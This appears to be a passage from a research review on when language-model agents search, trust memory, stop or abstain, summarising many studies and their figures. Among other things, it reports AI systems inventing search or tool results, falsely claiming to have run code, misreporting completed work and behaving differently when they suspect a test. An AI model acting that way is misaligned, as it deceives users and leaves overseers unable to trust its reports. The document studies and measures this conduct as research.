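These rates depend on how implausible the changed passages are. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. The model may therefore be rejecting dates that look absurd, and it could rely on memory much more or less often when the passages are accurate.

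A standard program for checking whether a passage supports a claim was barely better than chance at spotting answers from memory, with an AUROC of 0.53 for Qwen2.5-7B even when it checked only the cited passage. The cited passage never contained the remembered date, so searching it for the date would have caught all 35 cases. For the same reason, the result can't be explained by Abbas and colleagues' suggestion that models choose citations that agree with what they have written. Their explanation does fit ordinary use, where the passage and the model's memory usually agree. A check can then confirm that the source supports the answer, but not that the model got the answer from it.

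In about a quarter of its answers, the largest Qwen model gave both the date in the passages and the date from its memory, and wrote that the source looked wrong. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen did this once, and the smaller ones never did. Some models can therefore report where their memory and their sources differ without special training, at least when the difference is obvious.

### Reporting results that don't exist

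Search-R1 did almost exactly what the *Hamlet* example describes. After four failure messages and no passages, it wrote, "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius." The failure messages increased its searches from about 3 per question to 5, and it then nearly always answered wrongly. In 72% of the runs with wrong answers, its reasoning described a finding it had never seen.

Search-R1 is a small research model, and this false report was in its reasoning, which a user might not read. Its training rewarded answers that matched the expected one and gave no reward for "unknown". It may have learned to write "I found out" before an answer regardless of what the search tool returned. If so, its reasoning would still be a poor record of its searches.

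In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,024 requests that no model could answer from memory. The requests asked for exact values, such as a bank balance or a patient's latest blood test, from fictional internal systems. The model, mainly Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to call a tool, which always returned something unusable. The researchers counted a reply as honest if it reported that the tool had failed, and as dishonest if it presented a value without a warning or declined but blamed a restriction that didn't exist.

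They based their main results on 688 of the requests. With a prompt telling the model to base its answer on the tool's output, 14.1% of replies were dishonest. Whether the tool reported an error made a large difference:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| An error or timeout | 0.0% |
| Reported success, value redacted | 45.3% |
| Reported success, value corrupted | 23.3% |
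| Reported success, value outdated or unavailable | 18.6% |
| Reported success, required field missing | 14.0% |
| Reported success, empty result | 8.1% |
| Reported success, result cut off | 3.5% |

The 45.3% probably overstates how often Gemini invented values, because a reply also counts as dishonest if it passes on the tool's text as though it were the answer. "The balance is [REDACTED]" is unhelpful but would deceive hardly anyone, so it is much less serious than an invented balance of $4,182.30. The empty result, at 8.1%, is closest to a search that finds nothing.

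Sethi and colleagues also read the prompts supplied with nine software frameworks for building agents. None of the prompts included instructions for what to do when a tool failed. When they tested the prompt from CrewAI, using a slightly different procedure, about a quarter of the replies were dishonest.

Requiring each reply to start with a status line, either OK or FAILED, cut dishonest replies from 14.1% to 0.9%. When the model wrote FAILED, the rest of the reply was honest more than 99% of the time. A developer could therefore use the line to catch failures automatically. But every tool result in the benchmark was unusable, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly. Researchers would need to add usable results to measure how often the status line leads models to reject them.

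Error reports worked for Gemini, while failure messages barely affected Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. This may not be only a difference between models, because Gemini was asked about a fictional account it had no memory of, whereas Sonnet and Opus knew many of the answers to their questions. A clear failure message may stop a model from inventing a tool result but not from answering from memory.

### What developers' own tests show

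False claims of tool use have also appeared in commercial models. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code, in one case on its own laptop, when it had no tool for doing so.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a model gets a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed 10 times as often as GPT-6 Astra. On a slightly updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol. The improvement was smaller for the cheapest models: GPT-5.6 Luna failed nearly three times as often as GPT-6 Luna.

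These ratios don't show how common the failures are, since a drop from 50% to 5% and one from 1% to 0.1% are both tenfold. The test also counts as a failure any final message that doesn't mention that the tool was missing, so it combines undisclosed answers from memory with false claims to have searched. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions meant to prevent such behaviour in its products, where the rates may be lower.

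A second OpenAI test uses coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports from models about their work, such as claims to have completed or checked something they hadn't. GPT-5.6 Sol misreported four times as often as Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card also mentions "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", a behaviour the company had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking and classed as deceptive.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test using prompts that call for a tool the model doesn't have. Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything on 84.8% of them, compared with 35.1% for Opus 4.5 and 26.0% for Opus 4.6. The older models often wrote out fake tool calls and fake results, such as responses from a database or command line. Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, so newer models aren't always more honest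 about their tools. On a different test, Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports dishonest code summary rates of 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6.

Such tests are hard for outsiders to assess. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) that the Astra card gives barely any details of another test, OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, and doesn't even include the number of questions.

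Models may also behave better when they suspect a test, so OpenAI had its models continue about 54,000 real coding tasks from inside the company, with another model simulating the tools. An automated monitor flagged minor misbehaviour, which includes overstating confidence or success, in 13.6% of Astra's continuations and 19.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The categories in which Astra was flagged less often included deception and concealed uncertainty. The possibility of a test came up in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so even this comparison may slightly overstate Astra's improvement.

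In both companies' missing-tool tests, the failure is easy to recognise because the model plainly has no working tool. Failure is much harder to recognise when a search runs normally but returns irrelevant pages. A model could therefore pass OpenAI's test every time and still present an answer from memory as the result of a search that found nothing useful.

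## How do these misjudgements affect tasks of many steps?

A search agent on a long task has to decide many times whether to rely on memory, search or stop. Suppose that at each step it has a 5% chance of trusting a wrong memory, and that one such mistake ruins the task. Its chance of getting through 20 steps is then 0.95^20, or about 36%. Cutting the chance of a mistake at each step to 1% would raise that to about 82%.

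Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, apply the same calculation to long tasks in general. They state that it assumes the chance of a mistake is the same at every step, whatever happened earlier, and that the agent never corrects itself.

Real mistakes may cluster in a few tasks. In the extreme case, an agent that goes wrong at every step of one task in twenty, and never on the others, still has a 5% error rate per step but completes 95% of its tasks. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) found some sign of clustering in tasks that involve calling web services. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks. If its failures were independent, it would complete about 35% of chains of 20 subtasks, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checks only the final result and the earlier steps that result depends on. Wan and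 colleagues also think a model that copes with the early parts of a simulated system tends to cope with the rest.

Mistakes can also cause more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total and inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The models were less accurate at turn 100 when the record contained more errors, though models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected. The figure of 36% could therefore be too low or too high, depending on the agent and the task.

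### Unnecessary and missing searches

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Search Wisely*, measured over-search and under-search at each step instead of once per question. They tested Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, two agents built on the same Qwen model with 7 billion weights, on four sets of questions that require combining several facts. They counted a step as an over-search if the agent searched but could have reached its answer from memory and the earlier steps, and as an under-search if the agent didn't search and its answer was wrong.

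One test for over-searches cuts each run off just before a search and has the agent answer from its own knowledge. If this answer matches the one the agent gave after searching, the search counts as unnecessary. By this measure, 27.7% of Search-R1's searches and 20.2% of R1-Searcher's were unnecessary. The test doesn't check whether the answers are correct, so it also counts searches that left a wrong answer unchanged.

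For steps without a search, they compared the agent's answer with one from a stronger model, a version of GPT-4o. Search-R1 was wrong on 34% of these steps and R1-Searcher on 63%. On questions where R1-Searcher never searched, the figure was over 72%. Some of these errors must have come from poor reasoning or from facts that no search would have found, and the stronger model was probably wrong sometimes too. But even if a search would have fixed only half of its errors, Search-R1 wrongly skipped a search on about 17% of these steps, more than three times the rate in the example above.

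On MuSiQue, whose questions are made by chaining simpler ones together, Search-R1 ran more searches than the question had links on 51% of questions, compared with 11% for R1-Searcher. R1-Searcher ran too few on 22%. It answered 32% of questions correctly when the number of searches matched the number of links, 13% when it ran fewer and 17% when it ran more. As in Kale's results, the agent may have run extra searches because the questions were harder.

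### Same evidence, different confidence

Many systems decide whether to search again by comparing the model's confidence with a fixed threshold. Since models are usually overconfident, calibrating their confidence first seems likely to help. Chhikara (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*.

In a live system, a change in confidence changes which searches the agent runs, and so which evidence it reads. To avoid this, Chhikara fixed the evidence in advance. Each question had three batches of passages, which mixed supporting passages with distractors. The model answered and stated its confidence four times, once before seeing any passages and once after each batch. Chhikara stored all four answers and replayed them through two controllers with identical rules. A controller gave the current answer if confidence was at least 0.7 and otherwise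 took the next batch. If confidence was still below 0.7 after the third batch, it either abstained or marked the question for someone else to handle.

One controller used the model's stated confidence. The other replaced each stated value with the accuracy of answers at that level of confidence on a separate set of questions, which the model had answered without any passages. This calibration keeps answers in the same order of confidence, apart from ties, so any difference between the controllers came only from the numbers they compared with 0.7.

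In this table, the first figure in each pair is for stated confidence and the second is for calibrated confidence. The last column shows the result of always reading all three batches before answering.

| Model and questions | Accuracy of answers given | Share of questions answered | Right answers, of all questions | Batches read | Right answers, always reading all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
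| Mistral Small 4, HotpotQA | 42.1% → 83.1% | 100% → 55.7% | 42.1% → 46.3% | 0.07 → 2.44 | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HotpotQA | 70.9% → 89.0% | 99.6% → 88.5% | 70.7% → 78.7% | 0.44 → 1.43 | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, HotpotQA | 60.9% → 79.9% | 99.9% → 95.0% | 60.9% → 75.9% | 0.42 → 1.40 | 87.5% |
| Mistral Small 4, MuSiQue | 15.9% → 45.5% | 99.7% → 7.3% | 15.9% → 3.3% | 0.26 → 2.92 | 54.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MuSiQue | 49.9% → 80.3% | 91.4% → 36.0% | 45.6% → 28.9% | 1.16 → 2.59 | 61.7% |
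| Qwen3-235B, MuSiQue | 43.7% → 59.5% | 95.4% → 65.3% | 41.7% → 38.8% | 1.10 → 2.14 | 60.3% |

In all six cases, calibration raised the accuracy of the answers that the controllers gave. On HotpotQA it also raised the number of right answers, because the controllers read more before answering, but on MuSiQue that number fell for every model. GPT-OSS lost the most percentage points (16.7), while Mistral lost the largest share of its right answers, about four-fifths.

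Mistral was so overconfident that its stated confidence almost always passed the threshold before it had read any evidence. After calibration, its confidence hardly ever passed, so the controller read nearly all the evidence and then answered only 7.3% of the questions. Of those answers, 45.5% were right, which is 3.3% of all questions (0.455 × 0.073). Yet after all three batches, Mistral had the right answer to 54.9% of the questions, so the controller withheld a right answer on at least 47.6% of them (54.9 − 7.3).

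Before any retrieval, calibration cut Mistral's expected calibration error from 44.2 to 2.5 percentage points. After the third batch of passages, the same calibration raised the error from 15.4 to 23.0 points, because it was based on how often Mistral was right without passages, and Mistral was right far more often after reading them. Calibration also went from helping to hurting for the other two models. An agent that searches several times would need a separate calibration for each stage.

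Whether calibration made Mistral worse depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If only right answers count, a wrong answer scores the same as no answer. If each wrong answer cancels a right one, calibration raises Mistral's score on MuSiQue from −68 to about −1 per hundred questions, and it helps in all six cases. But even by this stricter score, always reading all three batches beats both controllers in every case, provided there is no penalty for reading more. This is partly because each plan included the supporting passages, which a real search often misses.

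The controllers decided whether to read more using calibrated confidence, which estimates whether the current answer is right. Averaged over the models, reading another batch turned a wrong answer into a right one 17.7% of the time and a right answer into a wrong one 3.6% of the time. Neither change can be inferred from the confidence beforehand, so, as with the first search, the agent needs a separate estimate of what searching would add.

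### Deciding when to stop

The value of the next search can also depend on the searches after it. On HotpotQA, Mistral was right on 66.6% of questions after one batch, 66.4% after two and 83.0% after three. A controller that looked only one batch ahead would have stopped after the first.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, built a stopping rule that looks further ahead. Their system chooses how many tools from a ranked list to give an agent. The reward is 1 if the selection includes every tool the task requires and 0 if it doesn't, minus a penalty for each tool selected. At each point on the list, the rule compares the reward for stopping with the highest reward for any longer selection. Suppose the penalty is 0.12 per tool and the task requires two more tools. Adding one lowers the reward by 0.12, but adding both raises it by 0.76, so the system should continue.

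Even a perfectly calibrated estimate of whether the current tools are enough can lead to the wrong choice. For example, the current tools may have a 40% chance of being enough in each of two tasks, while the next tool has a 30% chance of completing the set needed for the first task and a 5% chance for the second. With a penalty of 0.12 for adding it, the next tool is worth adding in the first task, but in the second only if it is a step towards a later tool.

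Feng and colleagues trained the rule on past tasks, giving more weight to mistakes that would lose more payoff. On 67 customer-service tasks with equal tool costs, its average payoff was 0.400, compared with 0.352 for a rule that predicted whether the current tools were enough and 0.513 for the best possible choices. In live runs, the rule gave the agent an average of 4.4 of the 7 tools, 37% fewer than full access. The agent succeeded on 67% of tasks, compared with 58% when it had all the tools, but this difference could be due to chance. Because the rule chooses the tools before any of them runs, it can't react to a search that returns nothing useful.

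#### Agents that recognise a useless search and carry on

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested how agents react to irrelevant search results. They gave agents HotpotQA questions with a limit of eight actions, and replaced some or all of the results with paragraphs about other subjects. After each result, they asked the agent in a copy of the conversation whether the result was useful, so that the question couldn't affect what the agent did next.

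Agents called the results of a failing source useless 97 to 100% of the time but rarely stopped. After five useless results in a row, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of 284 questions by itself. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it was right on 114.

The original prompt didn't mention the eight-action limit or that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so continuing to search was partly reasonable. When the researchers added both facts, the smaller open models did answer, but mostly with their last action. Doubling the limit to 16 actions moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth with no gain in accuracy, so they were responding to the deadline rather than the evidence. Only Claude Sonnet 5 stopped partly because of the evidence without any prompting.

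A simple rule in the surrounding software worked better than instructions. After the agent judged five results in a row useless, the software removed every option except answering. Across six test conditions, five with different patterns of failure and one with no failures, Haiku's success rate rose from 50% to 60%. However, the scoring didn't penalise wrong answers, and forcing Haiku to answer may have produced up to 170 of them along with the 114 right ones. Where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, the rule would need to let the agent abstain. The limit of five also suited this test, because sources that recovered did so after at most three failures.

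Agents can also stop too early. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests agents on shopping sites that try to steer their choices. In its hardest setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times, each time by buying an acceptable product from page 1 of 88 when the best one was further down. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a finding from another benchmark, SeekBench, that search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs.

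### Predicting success partway through

An agent might not need to judge every search if it could detect early that a task was going badly. It could then change its approach or hand the task to a person. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights to output, at every step, the probability that it would eventually succeed. The tasks were text-based games and simulated shopping, not web research.

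The reward for each stated confidence was 1 minus its Brier score, so stating the true chance of success earns the highest reward on average. For example, if the true chance is 20%, a stated confidence of 0.2 earns 0.84 on average and a stated confidence of 0.8 earns 0.48.

On recorded attempts, AUROC rose from close to 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85 in the three environments. Much of this rise could come from knowing how long the attempt had lasted, since long attempts usually fail. A formula based only on the step number and the length of the model's output scored between 0.79 and 0.86.

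Hathidara therefore looked at the first three steps of live attempts at household tasks in a game called ALFWorld, where the step number does not help predict success. Under four versions of the training, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the tenth of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, compared with about 20% for all attempts. Expected calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, but largely because most attempts fail and the training lowered the model's confidence everywhere.

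The improvement came from recognising hard tasks. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, training brought no clear improvement in ALFWorld. In another game, TextWorld, it helped in the first few steps but not over the whole attempt. Ning and colleagues' forecasts of search had a similar weakness, since they mostly identified hard questions rather than those where searching would help. Such a signal could help decide which tasks to give an agent, but it is much less useful for detecting that an attempt under way has gone wrong.

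### Correcting a wrong first answer

The 36% in the opening example assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake. If it fixed half of its mistakes, its chance of completing 20 steps would rise to 60%. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested how well models recover from their own errors. They had each model answer BrowseComp-Plus questions from memory and recorded its wrong answers. They then put each wrong answer into a conversation, either as something the model had already said or as a claim by the user, and supplied passages containing the right answer.

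This table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost or gained, compared with having the same passages and no earlier answer.

| Model | The model has stated the wrong answer confidently | The user is certain of it and asks for confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.0 | −3.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | −16.1 | −32.9 |

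Three of the four models almost always dropped their own wrong answer when given the evidence. Pressure from a user had more effect, though gpt-oss declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user, possibly because the user had asked it to confirm something the passages contradicted.

The earlier answer mattered much more when the passages were on the right subject but didn't contain the right answer. When the model had stated its wrong answer confidently, 82% of the answers it then gave repeated it, compared with 59% when it had called the answer a guess. Overconfidence at an early step can therefore make a mistake harder to correct later, particularly if the next search doesn't find the right answer.

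Pagadala and colleagues also gave Qwen3.5 and Nemotron a search tool, on about 25 questions each. Even when the page with the answer was at the top of the first results, the models opened a page that settled the question in only 36 to 46% of runs. When the researchers put the decisive passage in the prompt, Qwen3.5 was right in 44 of 50 runs but Nemotron in only 21 of 52. In 19 runs, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit of 20 rounds and returned no answer. In a separate test without a search tool, it was right 89% of the time with the same passages and questions. It seems to have failed mainly because it didn't stop searching, not because it rejected the evidence.

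When systems of several cooperating agents fail, they often seem to have missed evidence of their error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate 95 failed runs from six such systems. The typical error entered about 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the end, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. These figures can't show how often agents recover, because the sample excludes every run in which an agent noticed the contradiction and went on to succeed.

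## How do retrieval systems decide when to search?

A developer can have software around the model decide whether to search, instead of leaving the decision to the model that answers. This approach, called adaptive retrieval, uses either a fixed rule or a gate, which is a separate program trained to sort questions into those that need a search and those that don't. Most of these methods estimate need, and far fewer consider utility.

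### Famous subjects and obscure ones

One of the earliest rules uses the popularity of a question's subject rather than the model's activations or answers. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, reasoned that models memorise facts about subjects that people often discuss on the web. They used a subject's monthly Wikipedia page views as a proxy for how often people discuss it. To test the idea, they built PopQA, which has about 14,000 questions on 16 relationships, such as a person's place of birth or a film's director.

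Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion weights was right 15% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-3 only 19%. The researchers then gave GPT-3 the top passage from a Wikipedia search. This corrected a wrong answer on 17% of all the questions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 10%. The passage contained the right answer in 88% of the cases where it helped, but in only 14% of those where it hurt. Searching every time raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, while searching only when it helped would have raised it by 17.

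One rule sets a page-view threshold for each relationship and searches only when the subject of the question has fewer page views than that. Each threshold is the value that gave the highest accuracy on practice questions. In the best version, GPT-3 wrote a passage from memory when it didn't search. This version scored 46.5%, 5.3 points more than any single method applied to every question.

Page views are a sign of whether a model needs to search, but Mallen and colleagues set each threshold by comparing accuracy with and without a search, so it also marks roughly where searching stops improving accuracy on average. For small models the threshold was so high that they searched almost every time, while GPT-3 searched on 40% of questions with one of the search methods. The rule can't distinguish between two equally popular subjects, and it needs software that can identify the subject and relationship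 in a question. It is also badly suited to facts that change, since a large state gets plenty of page views whether or not its governor is new.

### Deciding in the middle of an answer

A long answer may depend on facts that the question doesn't mention. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, therefore had their system, FLARE, decide again at every sentence. It starts with a search on the question itself and then repeats three steps:

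1. The model drafts the next sentence from memory.
2. If every token in the draft has a probability above a threshold, the system keeps the sentence.
3. Otherwise the system turns the draft into a query, retrieves documents, and has the model rewrite the sentence.

If the model drafts "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania" and gives the university's name a low probability, the system searches using the sentence without the name. Biden went to the University of Delaware, and including the wrong name could bring up pages that reinforce the mistake.

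With a GPT-3.5 model, FLARE answered 51.0% of a set of two-step Wikipedia questions correctly, compared with 39.4% with a single search and 28.2% with no search. Most of that gain came from better queries rather than better timing. When the system searched at every sentence, accuracy was 39.0% with the previous sentence as the query and 48.8% with the drafted next sentence. Timing mattered more on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a pear would sink in water, where accuracy fell once the system searched on more than about half of the sentences.

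A token can have a low probability because the model doesn't know a fact, or merely because there are several good ways to continue the sentence. Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, tried to separate these by giving each token the score

H × a × s.

H is the entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. a is the largest attention weight from any later token to this one, and s is 0 for words like "the" and 1 for all other words. If a token's score passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off there, builds a query from the earlier words the model attended to most, and continues the answer with the retrieved passages in the prompt.

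On HotpotQA, with a Llama 2 model of 13 billion weights, DRAGIN matched the reference answer on 31.4% of questions. The score was 26.3% with a single search, 22.3% with no search, and 18.0% with FLARE, so FLARE's success with GPT-3.5 didn't carry over to this smaller model. Much of DRAGIN's advantage again came from its queries, since keeping its timing but using FLARE's queries lowered the score to 26.2%. The exact threshold for triggering a search seemed to matter less. In another test, the score stayed between 29.3% and 30.4% as the threshold moved from 0.3 to 1.

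FLARE and DRAGIN both measure something close to need, one word at a time. Neither estimates whether the documents contain the missing word.

### Sorting questions before answering

*Adaptive-RAG* (Jeong, Baek and colleagues, 2024) chooses a search strategy once, based only on the question. A small classifier assigns each question to no search, one search, or repeated searches with reasoning in between. To get training labels, the researchers ran all three approaches on practice questions and labelled each question with the simplest approach that got it right. When all three failed, they labelled the question by its source, using "one search" for sources whose questions were written to need one document and "repeated searches" for those written to need several.

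These labels partly reflect the utility of searching, because a question can be labeled "one search" when the model fails alone but succeeds with a search. But the fallback also assigns a search label to questions that no approach could answer, so the classifier learns to search even where searching didn't help.

The classifier chose the right label 54.5% of the time. It correctly labelled only 31% of the questions that needed no search, sending 47% to one search and 22% to repeated searches. It rarely chose no search for a question that needed one. With GPT-3.5, the system's average accuracy over six sets of questions was 49.0%, close to the 49.7% from searching repeatedly every time, and the system took less than half as long. Perfect labels would have given 58.6%, though that score is calculated in hindsight and so includes some luck. A classifier with 60 million weights was almost as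 accurate as the main one with 770 million, which suggests the classifier relies mostly on fairly simple features of the question.

#### One question, several decisions

One of Jeong and colleagues' examples asks which famous corporate logo switched to a flat, sans-serif design in its first major change since 1999. Adaptive-RAG's classifier labeled the question as needing no search, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered "Google", adding that the logo had changed in 2015. The page-view rule triggered a search that retrieved text partly about Microsoft, and GPT-3.5 then answered "Microsoft".

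Whether FLARE would have searched again depends on the model's token probabilities. Suppose its threshold is 0.8 and the model gives "Google" a probability of 0.95 but "2015" only 0.6. After its opening search on the question, FLARE keeps the sentence that names Google, then searches again for the year of the change, even though the question didn't ask for it. DRAGIN might skip that second search. If "2015" has an entropy of 1.5 and no later token gives it an attention weight above 0.1, its score is at most 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15.

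Adaptive-RAG can also search when FLARE would not. Another question asks for the child of the Italian navigator who explored, for the English, the eastern coast of the continent where César Gaytan was born. Without a search, GPT-3.5 answered "John Cabot", the navigator himself. FLARE searches only when the model has low confidence in the words it generates, so if GPT-3.5 was confident of every word, FLARE would have accepted the answer even though the model had skipped a step. Adaptive-RAG's classifier instead classifies questions by how complicated they look. It sent this one to repeated searches, and the model reached Cabot's son Sebastian.

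### Do elaborate methods beat simple ones?

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 methods using the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, the same BM25 index of Wikipedia, and the same 500 questions from each of six datasets. Eight of the methods were published pipelines, including FLARE, DRAGIN and Adaptive-RAG. The other 27 were general measures of uncertainty. For these, the model first answers from memory. If a simple classifier labels the answer too uncertain, the system searches once and the model answers again.

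This table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, with the average number of searches per question in brackets. Each question in the last three sets requires several facts.

| Questions | Never search | Always search once | Best pipeline | Best uncertainty measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 49.6 (0.98) | 51.2 (0.81) |
| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 29.8 (2.14) | 31.8 (0.96) |
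| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 66.6 (2.06) | 66.2 (0.28) |
| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 43.8 (3.45) | 41.4 (0.99) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 45.6 (2.92) | 38.4 (0.98) |
| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 14.0 (3.63) | 10.4 (0.99) |

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that the simple measures perform about as well as the pipelines while using a fraction of the compute. That holds for the single-fact questions, but the best pipeline leads by 2.4 to 7.2 points on the other questions.

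The pipelines' lead seems to come from searching several times rather than from judging better when to search. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, DRAGIN scored 45.6%, and a pipeline that searches after every sentence of reasoning until it has an answer scored 45.4%. DRAGIN's signal was slightly worse than guessing at predicting whether the model could answer those questions alone, with an AUROC of 0.46. The average entropy of the tokens in the model's answer, one of the simplest measures, had an AUROC of 0.68 there and between 0.62 and 0.74 across the six datasets. A system that combined a simple measure of whether the model needs to search with repeated searches might do better than either, but the comparison didn't include one.

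The simple measures look less impressive when compared with always searching once. On four of the six question sets, the five measures that the researchers examined most closely searched on at least 90% of questions, so they were hardly adaptive. They also made the model answer twice whenever they searched, while a system that always searches has it answer once. The clear exception was TriviaQA, where always searching made results worse and the best measure beat it by 5.2 points while searching on 28% of questions. Choosing the best of 27 measures for each set somewhat overstates how well they perform, and with 500 questions a difference of a point or two could be chance.

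The reported call counts also favour some measures. Lexical similarity compares several sampled answers, but its reported count on Natural Questions is only 1.6 model calls per question. That is one call plus 0.58 for the questions on which it searched, so the count apparently treats all the samples as a single call. Measures based on entropy don't have this problem, because they need only one answer. Some pipelines did make many calls: a version of Rowen, which checks whether answers agree between English and Chinese and between two models, made 53 to 80 per question.

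### Gates built on a model's own signals

*Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces MeCo, which adds a check on the model's own opinion. Like Probe&Prefill, MeCo reads the model's activations. The researchers recorded activations on example questions under two kinds of instruction, one calling for good self-assessment and one for poor, and found the main direction in which the two sets differed. A new activation's "meta-cognition" score is its position along this direction.

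In use, MeCo asks the model whether it needs a tool and computes the score at the first token of the reply, "Yes" or "No". Correct replies tend to score higher than incorrect ones for one word and lower for the other, so MeCo needs a separate threshold for each. It overrides the reply when the score is on the side of the threshold that indicates an incorrect reply.

On 1,040 questions about whether to use a tool, this method raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B's decisions from 58.3% to 74.0% with a short prompt, and from 61.9% to 65.0% with a prompt that gave reasons and examples. A simpler method, which puts a threshold on the model's probability of replying "Yes", reached 62.7% with the first prompt and 63.5% with the second.

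The probe added much less on the test closest to web search. Llama's decisions were 63% correct without help, 75% with the simple threshold, and 76% with MeCo. For a Mistral model, the figures were 84%, 84% and 86%.

That test's labels are also weak. Questions about recent news are labelled as needing a search, and questions about common facts, such as the Earth orbiting the Sun, as not needing one, so a classifier could do well by recognising news. The labels also don't depend on what each model knows, so MeCo's signal tracks someone else's guess about whether the model needs to search. Li and colleagues attribute GPT-4 Turbo's lower score than GPT-3.5 Turbo's to its more recent knowledge, which made it search less. On that explanation, it scored lower because it knew more. They didn't measure final answers, so the results can't show whether the searches helped.

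#### The Knowledge Boundary Model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KBM*, measured need directly. They sampled 30 answers to each practice question from Qwen2-7B and labelled the question "known" if the score reached 0.9. In one version the score is the share of answers that are right. The other version needs no answer key and scores certainty as

1 − H / log₂ k,

where k is the number of different answers and H is their entropy. They then trained a separate copy of Qwen2-7B to predict "known" or "unknown" from the question, and searched Google for the unknown ones. The answering model stays as it was, unlike in methods that retrain it to make the decision itself.

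The same cut-off of 0.9 is much stricter for certainty than for accuracy. If 27 of 30 answers are right, accuracy is 0.9 and the question counts as known. If 29 answers agree and one differs, H is 0.21 and k is 2, so certainty is 0.79. In effect, all 30 answers have to agree. But a model that wrongly names the same former governor 30 times would also count as knowing the answer.

These are averages over 11 sets of English and Chinese questions. The last column is the accuracy when the system searches on the same number of questions, chosen at random.

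| Method | Accuracy | Share searched | Random choice at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 53.4% | 0% | |
| Always search | 79.2% | 100% | |
| Ask the model | 76.3% | 65.9% | 74.5% |
| Gate trained on accuracy | 78.8% | 67.5% | 74.7% |
| Gate trained on certainty | 79.2% | 86.5% | 77.7% |

The gate trained on accuracy avoided about a third of the searches and lost 0.4 points, a better trade-off than relying on the model's own judgement. Total time fell by only 11%, perhaps partly because the gate is a model with 7 billion weights that reads every question. The gate triggered searches for 95% of questions about fast-changing facts and 76% of those about facts that never change, so it was somewhat sensitive to whether facts go out of date.

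A signal that a model needs help doesn't guarantee that searching will improve its answers. On a set of Chinese medical multiple-choice questions, Qwen2-7B scored 74.3% without searching and 68.4% when it always searched. When the gate sent 30% of the questions to Google, accuracy was 73.3%, which means searching lowered accuracy by about 3 points on the questions the gate had marked as unknown. The gate may have correctly identified questions the model was unsure about, but the search results either lacked the information it needed or misled it.

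A gate trained to recognize what one model doesn't know can also be wrong about another model. Zhang and colleagues used their gate to decide when larger models should search on a set of Chinese questions, and it chose to search on 57% of them. Qwen2-72B scored only half a point lower than it did when always searching. Llama 3 70B scored 13 points lower, because it knew far fewer of the answers and the gate often skipped searches it needed.

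### Always searching

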